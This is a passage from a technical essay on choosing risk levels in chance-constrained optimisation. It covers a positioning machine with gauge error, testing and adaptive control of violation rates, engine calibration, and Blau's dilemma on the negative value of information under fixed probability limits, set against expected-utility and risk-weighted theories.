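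| Risk level | Highest allowed mean error | Fastest cycle | Moves per hour | Violations per hour | Margin lost if gauge error counts as process noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.03 µm | 0.999 s | 3,605 | 180 | 0.49 µm |
| 1% | 7.21 µm | 1.079 s | 3,336 | 33 | 0.70 µm |
| 0.1% | 6.29 µm | 1.171 s | 3,075 | 3 | 0.93 µm |

The 0.1% row assumes that the mean error keeps falling at the same rate at speeds below the slow setting, which the operator has not tested. The last column is z(1 − ε) times 0.3 µm, the difference between the standard deviation of the readings and that of the machine. Confusing the two therefore causes the largest error at strict levels. An operator who works from raw readings would conclude that a 0.1% level needs a cycle of 1.26 s, and might reject it as too slow.

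The first reductions in risk often add little cost, but the last can add a great deal. In a planning problem for a power system, *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) found that raising the total cost by about 1.1% cut the violation probability from roughly 30% to 5%. In *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, Shi and Jones (2025) simulated a small system with bounded disturbances. Relative to that of a controller that ignores the limits and breaks them 49% of the time, the running cost was 1.16 times as high with 40% violations permitted, 1.69 times with 20%, 2.46 times with 10% and 12.9 times with none.

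### The price of a stricter level

The multiplier of a constraint is how much the best performance improves when the limit loosens by one unit. Optimisation software usually reports it with the solution. On the positioning machine, it is 0.05 s per µm between the fast and medium settings and 0.1 s per µm between medium and slow.

To turn this into a price for a stricter risk level, the operator needs to know how much margin the stricter level takes. Lowering ε by a small amount δ raises z by δ/φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The extra time per move, divided by δ, is therefore

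price = multiplier × standard deviation / φ(z)

Because δ is the number of violations avoided per move, the trade-off can be measured as machine time per avoided violation, which is 0.6 s at a 5% risk level, 4.5 s at 1% and 36 s at 0.1%.

If a part outside the limit only has to be made again, each violation uses about one second of machine time. Avoiding a violation by slowing down takes 0.6 s of machine time just on the fast side of the medium setting and 1.2 s just on the slow side, so medium is the best choice. It yields 3,428 good parts an hour, compared with 3,023 on fast and 3,252 on slow.

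The margin needed to lower the risk level also depends on the tail of the distribution. With a normal distribution, going from 1% to 0.1% takes another 0.92 µm of margin, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes another 0.75 µm. If the deviations followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the margin would be 3.1 µm at 1% and 7.1 µm at 0.1%, and it would roughly double with each further tenfold reduction in risk. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that, as the permitted probability shrinks, the minimum objective value approaches a constant times a power of a scale factor. The constant comes from an ordinary optimization problem without random quantities.

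### A level derived from the stakes

Suppose that each micrometre of margin costs c per move, and that each micrometre by which a move overshoots the limit costs K. Adding a small margin δ costs c × δ on every move. It saves K × δ on each move that breaks the limit, which is K × δ × P on average, where P is the violation probability. More margin pays as long as K × P is greater than c, so the best violation probability is

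P = c / K

The same reasoning tells a newspaper vendor how many copies to stock.

If machine time costs 2 cents a second, each micrometre of margin between medium and slow costs 0.2 cents a move. If each micrometre of overshoot costs 20 cents, the best risk level is 1%. The operator can calculate this level without knowing the noise, but needs the noise to calculate the margin, which is 2.79 µm. An operator who used the spread of the readings as the noise would keep a margin of 3.49 µm, break the limit on only 0.18% of moves and pay about 11% more in total.

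The formula changes when every violation costs the same, regardless of its size. The best level is then the one at which avoiding one more violation costs as much as the violation itself. For a part worth 5 cents, or 2.5 seconds of machine time, that level is about 2%. It does depend on the spread. On a machine with a standard deviation of 1.5 µm it would be about 2.6%, because avoiding violations costs more there.

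*An Adjustable Chance-Constrained Approach for Flexible Ramping Capacity Allocation* (2017) applies this idea to electricity grids, which need reserves to cover sudden changes in wind power. Earlier studies fixed the risk level at a small value such as 5%, although "there is no standard to follow". The paper makes the level a decision variable, so the solver chooses it together with the reserves. This requires planners to put a cost on running short.

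### When nobody can price a violation

Sometimes an outside body has already set the risk level. For heating and cooling in buildings, the 2007 European standard EN 15251 allows conditions to fall outside the comfort limits 5% of the time, as Shi and Jones (2025) note. The satellite threshold at NASA's Goddard centre is another example.

Such a number may not mean what it appears to. The Goddard threshold is not the rate of missed collisions, and the comfort standard limits how often a room is too cold or too warm but not by how much.

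Where no standard exists, the decision-maker can use the formula to calculate the overshoot cost that a proposed risk level implies. With margin at 0.2 cents per µm, a 5% level is right only if overshoot costs 4 cents per µm, and a 0.1% level only if it costs $2 per µm. People who cannot estimate this cost directly can often tell whether a proposed figure is absurd.

Another option is to wait until the curve is available before choosing. Iwazaki and colleagues consider it sometimes unrealistic to expect a user to fix the weight between mean and spread before optimising, so one of their algorithms looks for all the settings on the frontier, those for which no other setting has both a better mean and a smaller spread. This takes more trials than finding a single best setting, but the user can then compare real alternatives.

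### How much testing a level needs

A strict risk level is of little use if nobody can check that the machine meets it. If a setting breaks the limit with probability p, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. So n trials without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/n.

It takes 59 trials without a failure to support a 5% risk level, 299 to support a 1% level and about 3,000 to support a 0.1% level. The positioning machine makes 3,000 moves in under an hour, but a process that runs once a day would need more than eight years to complete that many trials. Moves made within the same hour are not fully independent, however, because they share a temperature and a batch of material.

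The test often fails good machines too. A machine with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. Allowing one violation raises the required number of trials to about 4,700.

Gauge error makes the test even harder. With a mean of 6.29 µm, the machine exceeds the limit on 0.1% of moves, but the readings exceed it on 0.67%. In 3,000 moves, the operator would expect about 20 apparent violations and would have to remeasure each of those lines to find the real violations.

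Assuming a model reduces the number of trials needed to estimate how often the machine exceeds its limit. From 100 moves measured with a perfect gauge, an operator who assumes a normal distribution can estimate the mean and standard deviation, and place a true rate of 0.1% between roughly 0.02% and 0.4%. But 100 moves give almost no evidence about the shape of the far tail. If the deviations followed the t distribution above, with the limit the same number of standard deviations away, the machine would exceed it on 0.64% of moves.

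Theoretical guarantees, by contrast, overstate the violation rate. In the power-system study, the scenario approach gave a bound two to four times the rate found in fresh samples. When the actual rate was about 5%, the planners could guarantee only that it was at most 10% to 20%.

### Adjusting the level during operation

The tuning method that widens or narrows the margin after every run has a counterpart for the risk level. The controller keeps a working level, uses it to calculate the margin, and updates it after every run:

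next working level = working level + η × (target − v)

Here v is 1 if the run broke the limit and 0 if it did not, and η sets how fast the working level changes. With a target of 5% and η = 0.01, a violation on the first move lowers the working level from 5% to 4.05% and increases the margin from 1.97 µm to 2.09 µm. Adaptive conformal inference applies the same kind of update to the threshold of a prediction.

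As with the margin, adding up the updates over T runs gives

violation rate = target + (first working level − last working level) / (η × T)

The violation rate can stay above the target for long only if the working level keeps falling. To prevent this, the controller switches to a fallback that cannot break the limit whenever the working level falls to zero or below. In the example, the working level therefore never falls below −0.95%, so the violation rate is at most 5.6% after 1,000 runs and at most 5% in the long run.

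Shi and Jones proved this in their 2025 paper for linear systems whose disturbances have a known bound. The disturbances need not be independent, and the engineer need not know their distribution. In their simulation with a 10% target, the violation rate over 1,000 steps was 10.3%, but the running rate reached 25% early on. When the method started cautiously, the running rate never exceeded 9.5%, but the cost rose from 2.46 to 2.79 times that of the unconstrained controller. The ratio was 4.08 for a competing method that was given the exact distribution of the disturbances.

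The adjustment speed η still needs tuning. If η is too small, the margin adapts slowly and stays too wide. If it is too large, the margin swings between narrow and extremely wide. Shi and Jones picked η by hand.

The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. The controller could meet a 5% target with 50 violations in a row followed by 950 clean runs, which might be acceptable for room temperature but not for a machine if violations damage its tool.

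### What noisy readings do to the guarantee

If v comes from a reading, the formula still holds, but the rate it controls is the share of readings above the limit.

On the positioning machine, a 5% target for violations in the readings keeps the true rate to about 2%, and the proportional gap widens at stricter targets. With a target of 0.1%, the true rate would be about 0.006%, eighteen times stricter than intended. But if the gauge also reads 1 µm low, a controller that holds the observed rate at 5% lets 11% of moves break the limit. Running for longer does not reveal the offset, because the observed rate stays on target.

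Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, studied the same effect in image classification, where the method outputs a set of possible labels and adjusts the size of the set after the correct label is revealed. With a target miss rate of 10% and 15% of the labels replaced at random, the true miss rate settled 8.4 percentage points away from the target, and the sets contained 171 labels on average. Correcting for the known share of random labels reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 labels.

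The operator can make a similar correction by setting the target at 9.4% of readings above the limit, which corresponds to a true rate of 5% on this machine. This assumes that the distributions are bell curves and that the variance of the gauge is known.

Random noise often makes predictions more conservative. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022), which deals with ordinary conformal prediction from a fixed set of data, argues that in most practical settings the method still covers the true label when some recorded labels are wrong. It also proves that an adversary could design noise that defeats the guarantee. The guarantee can also fail without an adversary, as it did for the machine described earlier, whose gauge hid half of its 10.5 µm moves.

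For trials that search for a good setting, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, count a trial as a violation unless its reading clears the limit by a fixed margin. They choose the margin so that, with a stated probability, noise hides no violation in the entire search. In simulations with 25 trials, their method kept violations within its 10% target with the required 90% probability, even when its statistical model was wrong. With the wrong model, the standard method, SafeOpt, did so only when the noise was large enough to make it cautious.

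With a poor gauge, this protection requires a large distance from the limit. For 25 trials and 90% probability, the distance would be 2.4 µm for the positioning machine's gauge, so every reading above 7.6 µm would count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues also treat the constraint as a fixed function of the setting. If a machine's outcome varies from run to run, their target therefore limits only the share of settings whose average outcome violates the constraint.

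### A 5% limit in engine calibration

In *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Vlaswinkel, Antunes and Willems (2025) kept the risk level fixed while tuning a simulated one-cylinder engine that burns diesel and E85, a fuel that is mostly ethanol. The algorithm adjusted the fuel mix and diesel injection timing to maximize efficiency. Cylinder pressure had to stay below 200 bar and rise by less than 25 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation, and power had to remain steady.

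After each setting had run for at least 25 combustion cycles, the algorithm updated a Gaussian process model of the pressure curve and predicted the probability of breaking each limit. It combined these probabilities using a formula that is exact if violations are independent, and it ruled out any setting whose combined probability exceeded 5%. Vlaswinkel and colleagues say that engineers can raise or lower this threshold to accept more or less risk.

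The search stayed within all limits. In the results table, the best version came within 0.1 percentage points of the highest possible efficiency after 56.8 seconds. The abstract gives a gap of 0.017% and a time of 64.4 seconds, but the search was quick and nearly optimal by either set of figures.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence about the 5% limit. At 1,200 revolutions a minute the engine completes ten cycles a second, so if the 300 seconds of the test are engine time, it tried at most 120 settings. By the 3/n rule, that supports a violation rate below 2.5% at best, and the rule assumes independent settings, which these were not. Vlaswinkel and colleagues did not try other levels, so their results don't show how much performance would have been lost with a 1% limit.

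The meaning of the 5% is also unclear. The model pools variation between cycles with measurement noise, and its predicted variance shrinks as the algorithm tries more settings nearby. The 5% therefore mixes real variation with uncertainty about the average, and it gets closer to a limit on the average as the search goes on.

### Which parameter to set

The table compares four risk parameters on the medium setting. The last column gives the standard error from 1,000 moves with a perfect gauge.

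| Parameter | How to explain it | How to check it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level ε = 5% | at most one move in twenty may break the limit | count the violations | 0.7 percentage points |
| CVaR tail fraction 5% | the worst twentieth of moves must average no more than the limit | average the 50 worst moves | 0.09 µm |
| Variance weight 1 per µm | 1 µm² of variance is as bad as 1 µm of mean error | calculate the mean and variance | 0.07 µm |
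| Exponential coefficient 2 per µm | each extra micrometre makes a move 7.4 times as bad | average e^(2Z) over the moves | roughly 0.3 µm |

The variance weight gives the most precise score, but that precision does little to help choose the weight. Counting bad parts cannot show that a weight of 1 is wrong, and König and colleagues could not determine the correct weight by sweeping over weights. The exponential coefficient has the same problem and is also hard to estimate, because a few of the worst moves dominate the average.

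A variance weight does not carry over from one machine to another either. On the positioning machine, a weight of 1.37 per µm gives the same margin as a 5% risk level. On a steadier machine with a standard deviation of 0.6 µm, the same weight gives a margin of only 0.49 µm, and 20% of moves exceed the limit. A risk level means the same thing on both machines, and so does a CVaR tail fraction, although heavy tails make the CVaR much harder to check.

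Another option is the severity budget that Shi and Jones tested in heated buildings. Their simulations compare it with other parameters over 20 runs each. With a budget of 0.020 kelvin-hours per step, the average severity was 0.0198. When they varied the penalty weight of an ordinary controller, the severity changed unevenly and differed more between runs. A controller with a target violation rate of 60% reached only 39.5% in one run, because it could remove its safety margin but could not plan to exceed the comfort limits.

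When only the number of violations matters, ε is the best parameter to set, because a supervisor can understand it and an inspector can check it by counting violations. When the size of a violation also matters, a severity budget or a CVaR tail fraction fits better. An engineer whose software accepts only a variance weight or an exponential coefficient can still try several values, measure how often each one leads to a violation, and choose by that rate.

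## Whether a fixed risk level is rational

A risk level is easy to explain and check, but a decision-maker who applies one strictly can have a reason to refuse free information. Under expected utility theory, the usual standard of rational choice, nobody should have such a reason.

### Why free information should not hurt

In expected utility theory, a number called utility measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. A rational person chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory allows some aversion to risk. For example, a person who values a second $5 less than the first will prefer a sure $5 to a 50% chance of $10.

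I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who chooses the option with the highest average utility never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence first, as Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) recount in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. Suppose the operator would choose option A without a test. If the operator ran a free test and chose A whatever the result, the average utility would be the same as without the test. But after seeing the result, the operator can pick the best option given that result, which is at least as good as A. Testing first is therefore at least as good on average, and better if some result would change the choice.

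The proof assumes that the person interprets the evidence correctly. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) notes that an agent who is overconfident in a sensor can do worse with its data than without it. On 1,000 medium moves, an operator who treats the gauge readings as exact scraps 91 parts and passes 15 bad ones. If a bad part that passes costs 1.5 times as much as a scrapped one, the total cost equals that of 113.5 scrapped parts, compared with 72 for letting all 48 bad parts through unmeasured. An operator who allowed for gauge error would scrap only parts that were more than two-thirds likely to be bad, and would bring the total below 72.

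The proof also assumes that looking changes only what the person knows. A company that pays for market research may end up worse off if a competitor also sees the results. In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue that Good's theorem may be false in general, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question.

### Blau's dilemma

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average improvement from seeing an imperfect test before deciding. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the improvement from learning the truth. EVPI is normally the most that any investigation could be worth, as *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) explains. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which

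0 > EVSI > EVPI

so that both kinds of information do harm, and perfect information does more.

A small example shows how this can happen. A machine has a hidden fault with probability 4%. Running it gains 10, with or without the fault, and leaving it off gains 0. Running it with the fault violates a safety limit, and the operator may run it only if the probability of a violation is at most 5%.

Without a test, the operator runs the machine and gains 10. Suppose a free test finds half the faults and gives no false alarms. On 2% of occasions it finds a fault, so running the machine would certainly cause a violation and the operator must leave it off. On the other 98%, the probability of a fault falls to about 2%, and the operator runs the machine. The expected gain is 9.8. With perfect information, the operator leaves the machine off on 4% of occasions, and the expected gain is 9.6.

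| Before deciding, the operator has | Expected gain | Violations | Expected gain if each violation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no information | 10.0 | 4% | 2.0 |
| a test that finds half the faults | 9.8 | 2% | 5.8 |
| perfect information | 9.6 | 0% | 9.6 |

The test halves the violations, but this does not improve the operator's objective, because every violation probability below 5% is equally acceptable. The operator therefore gives up a gain of 10 for each detected fault and gets nothing in return.

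The last column assumes that a violation costs 200. Running is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault is below 10/200 = 5%, so the operator makes the same choice as under the rule at every probability, but the order of the three rows is reversed. The exact cost hardly matters, because the test is worth 0.02 × (K − 10) for any violation cost K between 10 and 250. If K is below 10, the operator would run the machine even with a known fault, so the test is worth nothing.

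A strict limit can also make a nearly useless test look valuable. Suppose the probability of a fault is 5.1%, so the operator must leave the machine off. If a test that detects only one in twenty faults finds nothing, the probability falls to 4.9% and the operator may run the machine. The test raises the expected gain from 0 to 9.97. Someone who instead counted each violation as a loss of 200 would value the same test at only 0.28. A weak test can also do harm. If the probability starts at 4.9%, a test that moves it to either 4.7% or 5.1% stops the machine half the time and lowers the expected gain by 5. Pozzi and colleagues prove in general that where the loss jumps by some amount at the limit, almost irrelevant information can be worth anything from minus that amount to plus that amount.

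### Applying the limit to the average

The operator can avoid the loss by applying the 5% limit once, to a whole plan made before the test. The plan "run the machine whatever the test shows" has a 4% probability of violation, so it is acceptable and still gains 10. When the limit applies to the whole plan, information cannot lower the gain, because the operator can always choose a plan that ignores it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who judge options by the worst of several candidate probabilities. Free information can harm them only if they have to act on it.

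But the operator then runs the machine even though the test has found the fault and a violation is certain. The problem is worse if the probability of a fault is 8% and the operator has perfect information. The plan with the highest gain is then to run every sound machine and knowingly run five of every eight faulty ones, which uses up the 5% allowance.

Few safety managers would accept this. An operator who reapplied the limit after the bad result would abandon the plan. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* traced this kind of reversal to an incomplete state. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the law usually treats recklessness, knowingly exposing others to a risk, as worse than negligence.

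A risk limit applied after every result can therefore make information harmful, while a limit on the average risk allows known violations. A penalty for violations avoids both problems.

### The replies to Blau

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) divided the dilemma into two parts: perfect information is worth less than sample information, and both have negative value. They complained that Blau raised broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics and linked these objections to chance constraints without working out the details. That complaint concerns Blau's wider conclusions and does not affect arithmetic like that of the small case.

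In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) considered a planner who knows the form of a distribution but not its parameters, and who can draw a sample before deciding. Jagannathan used a Bayesian approach to derive expressions for the expected value of sample information (EVSI), then extended the results to chance constraints by introducing a utility function, which kept the expected value of information from being negative.

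In *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, LaValle (1987) accepted that information behaves normally in the utility problem but denied that this problem is equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so in his view Blau's example stood. Jagannathan's *Response* (1987) addressed a narrower point, LaValle's claim that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments, and gave a counterexample to show that the claim rested on an erroneously stated result. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau (1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

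LaValle seems right on the main question. In the small case, a price of 200 reproduces every choice the rule requires but reverses the ranking of the tests. Jagannathan's counterexample supports the form of a utility function, but it does not remove this difference in ranking.

A parallel dispute concerned chance-constrained programming as a whole. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared it with models that include the cost of correcting a shortfall afterwards. They distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence, found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics' example was artificial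 and their analysis of it wrong. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson considered the response tangential and withdrew none of their claims.

### Reasons to keep a fixed limit

A fixed risk level implies prices for harm that can contradict each other, even though its usual defence is that some harms have no price. Suppose one job gains 100 with a 6% chance of a violation, and another gains 1 with a 5% chance of the same violation. Under a 5% limit, the operator refuses the first job and accepts the second. Refusing the first makes sense only if a violation is equivalent to a loss of at least 1,667, and accepting the second only if it is equivalent to a loss of at most 20. Taking the first job instead of the second would gain 99 more for one extra percentage point of risk.

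A decision-maker who cannot put an exact cost on a violation can often give a range, and that may be enough to make the decision. If a violation in the small case costs between 100 and 400, the best choice at both ends of the range is to test the machine and run it unless the test finds a fault. Running the machine untested is worthwhile only if a violation costs no more than 250.

A better defence of a fixed limit is that it constrains people who bear too little of the cost of failure. Suppose that repairing a structure costs its owner 1, and that its collapse would cost the owner 5 and society as a whole 20. The owner would repair only if the probability of collapse exceeded 20%, but repair is worthwhile for society above 5%. A rule requiring repair above 5% corrects this, but it also gives the owner a reason to avoid inspections.

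Say the probability of collapse is 4%, and a free inspection would change it to 2% or 6% with equal chances.

| | Expected cost without the inspection | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, under the 5% rule | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Society | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Owner, with a penalty of 15 for a collapse and no rule | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Under the rule, the owner would pay up to 0.35 to avoid an inspection that benefits society. The penalty gives the owner the same costs as society, so the owner wants the inspection and the rule becomes redundant. Pozzi and colleagues recommend penalties and incentives of this kind. They also suggest charging the owner in proportion to the current probability of failure. This may work better when a single collapse would bankrupt the owner, because the owner pays before the collapse.

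Auditors also like fixed limits, because they can compare an estimated probability with a threshold, while the weight a manager privately gives to a violation is not recorded. However, auditing the estimates does not reveal which tests were never ordered. Pozzi and colleagues cite an environmental clean-up that took few field samples to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. An organisation that keeps a fixed limit should therefore also decide which inspections are compulsory, rather than leave that decision to the people the limit constrains.

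### Severity is a separate problem

Replacing a probability limit with a limit on CVaR does not solve Blau's dilemma, although critics are right that a probability limit ignores severity when violations differ in size. Suppose the fault in the small case causes an overshoot of 10 µm, and the 5% CVaR of the overshoot must not exceed 9 µm. Without a test, the worst 5% of cases are the 4% with a fault and 1% without one, so the CVaR is 8 µm and the operator may run the machine. If a test finds the fault, the CVaR is 10 µm and the operator must stop. The expected gains are again 10, 9.8 and 9.6.

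A penalty per micrometre of overshoot deals with both problems, because larger violations incur larger penalties and avoided violations count as a benefit. *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming* (1986) uses expected utility to derive such a penalty and relates the approach to chance constraints and mean-variance analysis.

### Risk aversion beyond expected utility

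Some philosophers and economists think expected utility theory is too narrow a standard. Their best-known evidence is a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais, which Campbell-Moore and Salow present as lotteries with 100 tickets.

| Winning ticket | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | nothing | $1,000 | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
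| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3. No assignment of utilities to the prizes allows both preferences. L1 and L2 differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and on those tickets L1 gives the same prizes as L3, and L2 the same prizes as L4.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that better outcome. Expected utility is the special case r(p) = p. For a cautious person, r(p) is below p. If r(p) = p² and utility equals dollars, L1 scores 1,000 and L2 scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 ≈ 990. L3 scores 12 and L4 scores 20.

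This person also refuses free information. If they learn that their ticket is between 1 and 11, L2 scores (10/11)² × 2,000 = 1,653 and they switch to it, so finding out before choosing amounts to taking L2, which they like less than L1. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that every theory allowing such departures from expected utility leads to refusing free information, unless people can commit to a plan and follow it.

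The person would still welcome perfect information. If they knew their exact ticket, they could take $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on all others, which scores 1,010. Perfect information was the most harmful kind under a chance constraint, so Buchak's theory does not vindicate Blau's result.

Buchak's theory does not support a fixed limit either. It requires r to be strictly increasing, so any reduction in the probability of a bad outcome has some value, while a chance constraint gives no credit for reductions below 5%. In the small case, with a penalty of 200 for a violation and r(p) = p², a cautious operator runs the machine only if the probability of a fault is below 2.5%. At 4%, the operator leaves it off and scores 0. The test raises the score to 1.7 and perfect information raises it to 9.2, so the operator values both.

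*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends the theory to allow infinite weight on the worst outcome. The result resembles the worst-case attitude, except that improvements in the other outcomes still count.

Critics reply that such a person can end up with less than they could have had. In an argument by Rachael Briggs, which Buchak answers in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, someone offers the cautious person the ticket information and a small payment, say $5. The cautious person expects to switch to L2 if they accept, so they decline and take L1 for $1,000. But accepting and sticking to L1 would have given them $1,005 for certain.

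Buchak replies that the answer depends on whether a person can commit their future self. If they can, they take the $5, keep to L1 and lose nothing. If they cannot, the $1,005 was never available to them, just as two people who cannot make a binding agreement may miss a deal that would benefit both. Buchak concedes that anyone who rejects commitment but still considers the result irrational must reject the theory.

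The commitment reply suits organisations because they can bind later decision-makers better than individuals can. It is convincing for lotteries, where keeping to the plan harms nobody, but much less so when keeping to the plan means running a machine that a test has just shown to be faulty.

Another reply, which Thoma (2019) makes in *Risk aversion and the long run*, is that rational people, on common assumptions, judge whole courses of action, and that Buchak's theory then gives nearly the same advice as expected utility. The effect of repetition can be calculated for r(p) = p². A gamble's score is then the average of the lower of two independent tries, because p² is the chance that both tries beat a level that one try beats with probability p. A single coin flip that pays $10 or nothing scores $2.50. The total from 100 flips has a mean of $500 and a standard deviation of $50. The lower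 of two such totals averages about $472, or $4.72 a flip. With 10,000 flips the score is $4.97 a flip, close to the plain average of $5.

The positioning machine makes 3,600 moves an hour on medium, so there is little reason to weight bad moves beyond what they cost if the concern is the total cost of scrap. The argument is weaker for a rare disaster that would end the series, such as losing the machine or a life. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise the further difficulty that, even for single choices, one natural version of the Allais lotteries makes Buchak's model risk-seeking instead of risk-averse once the outcomes include everything else that may happen in a person's life.
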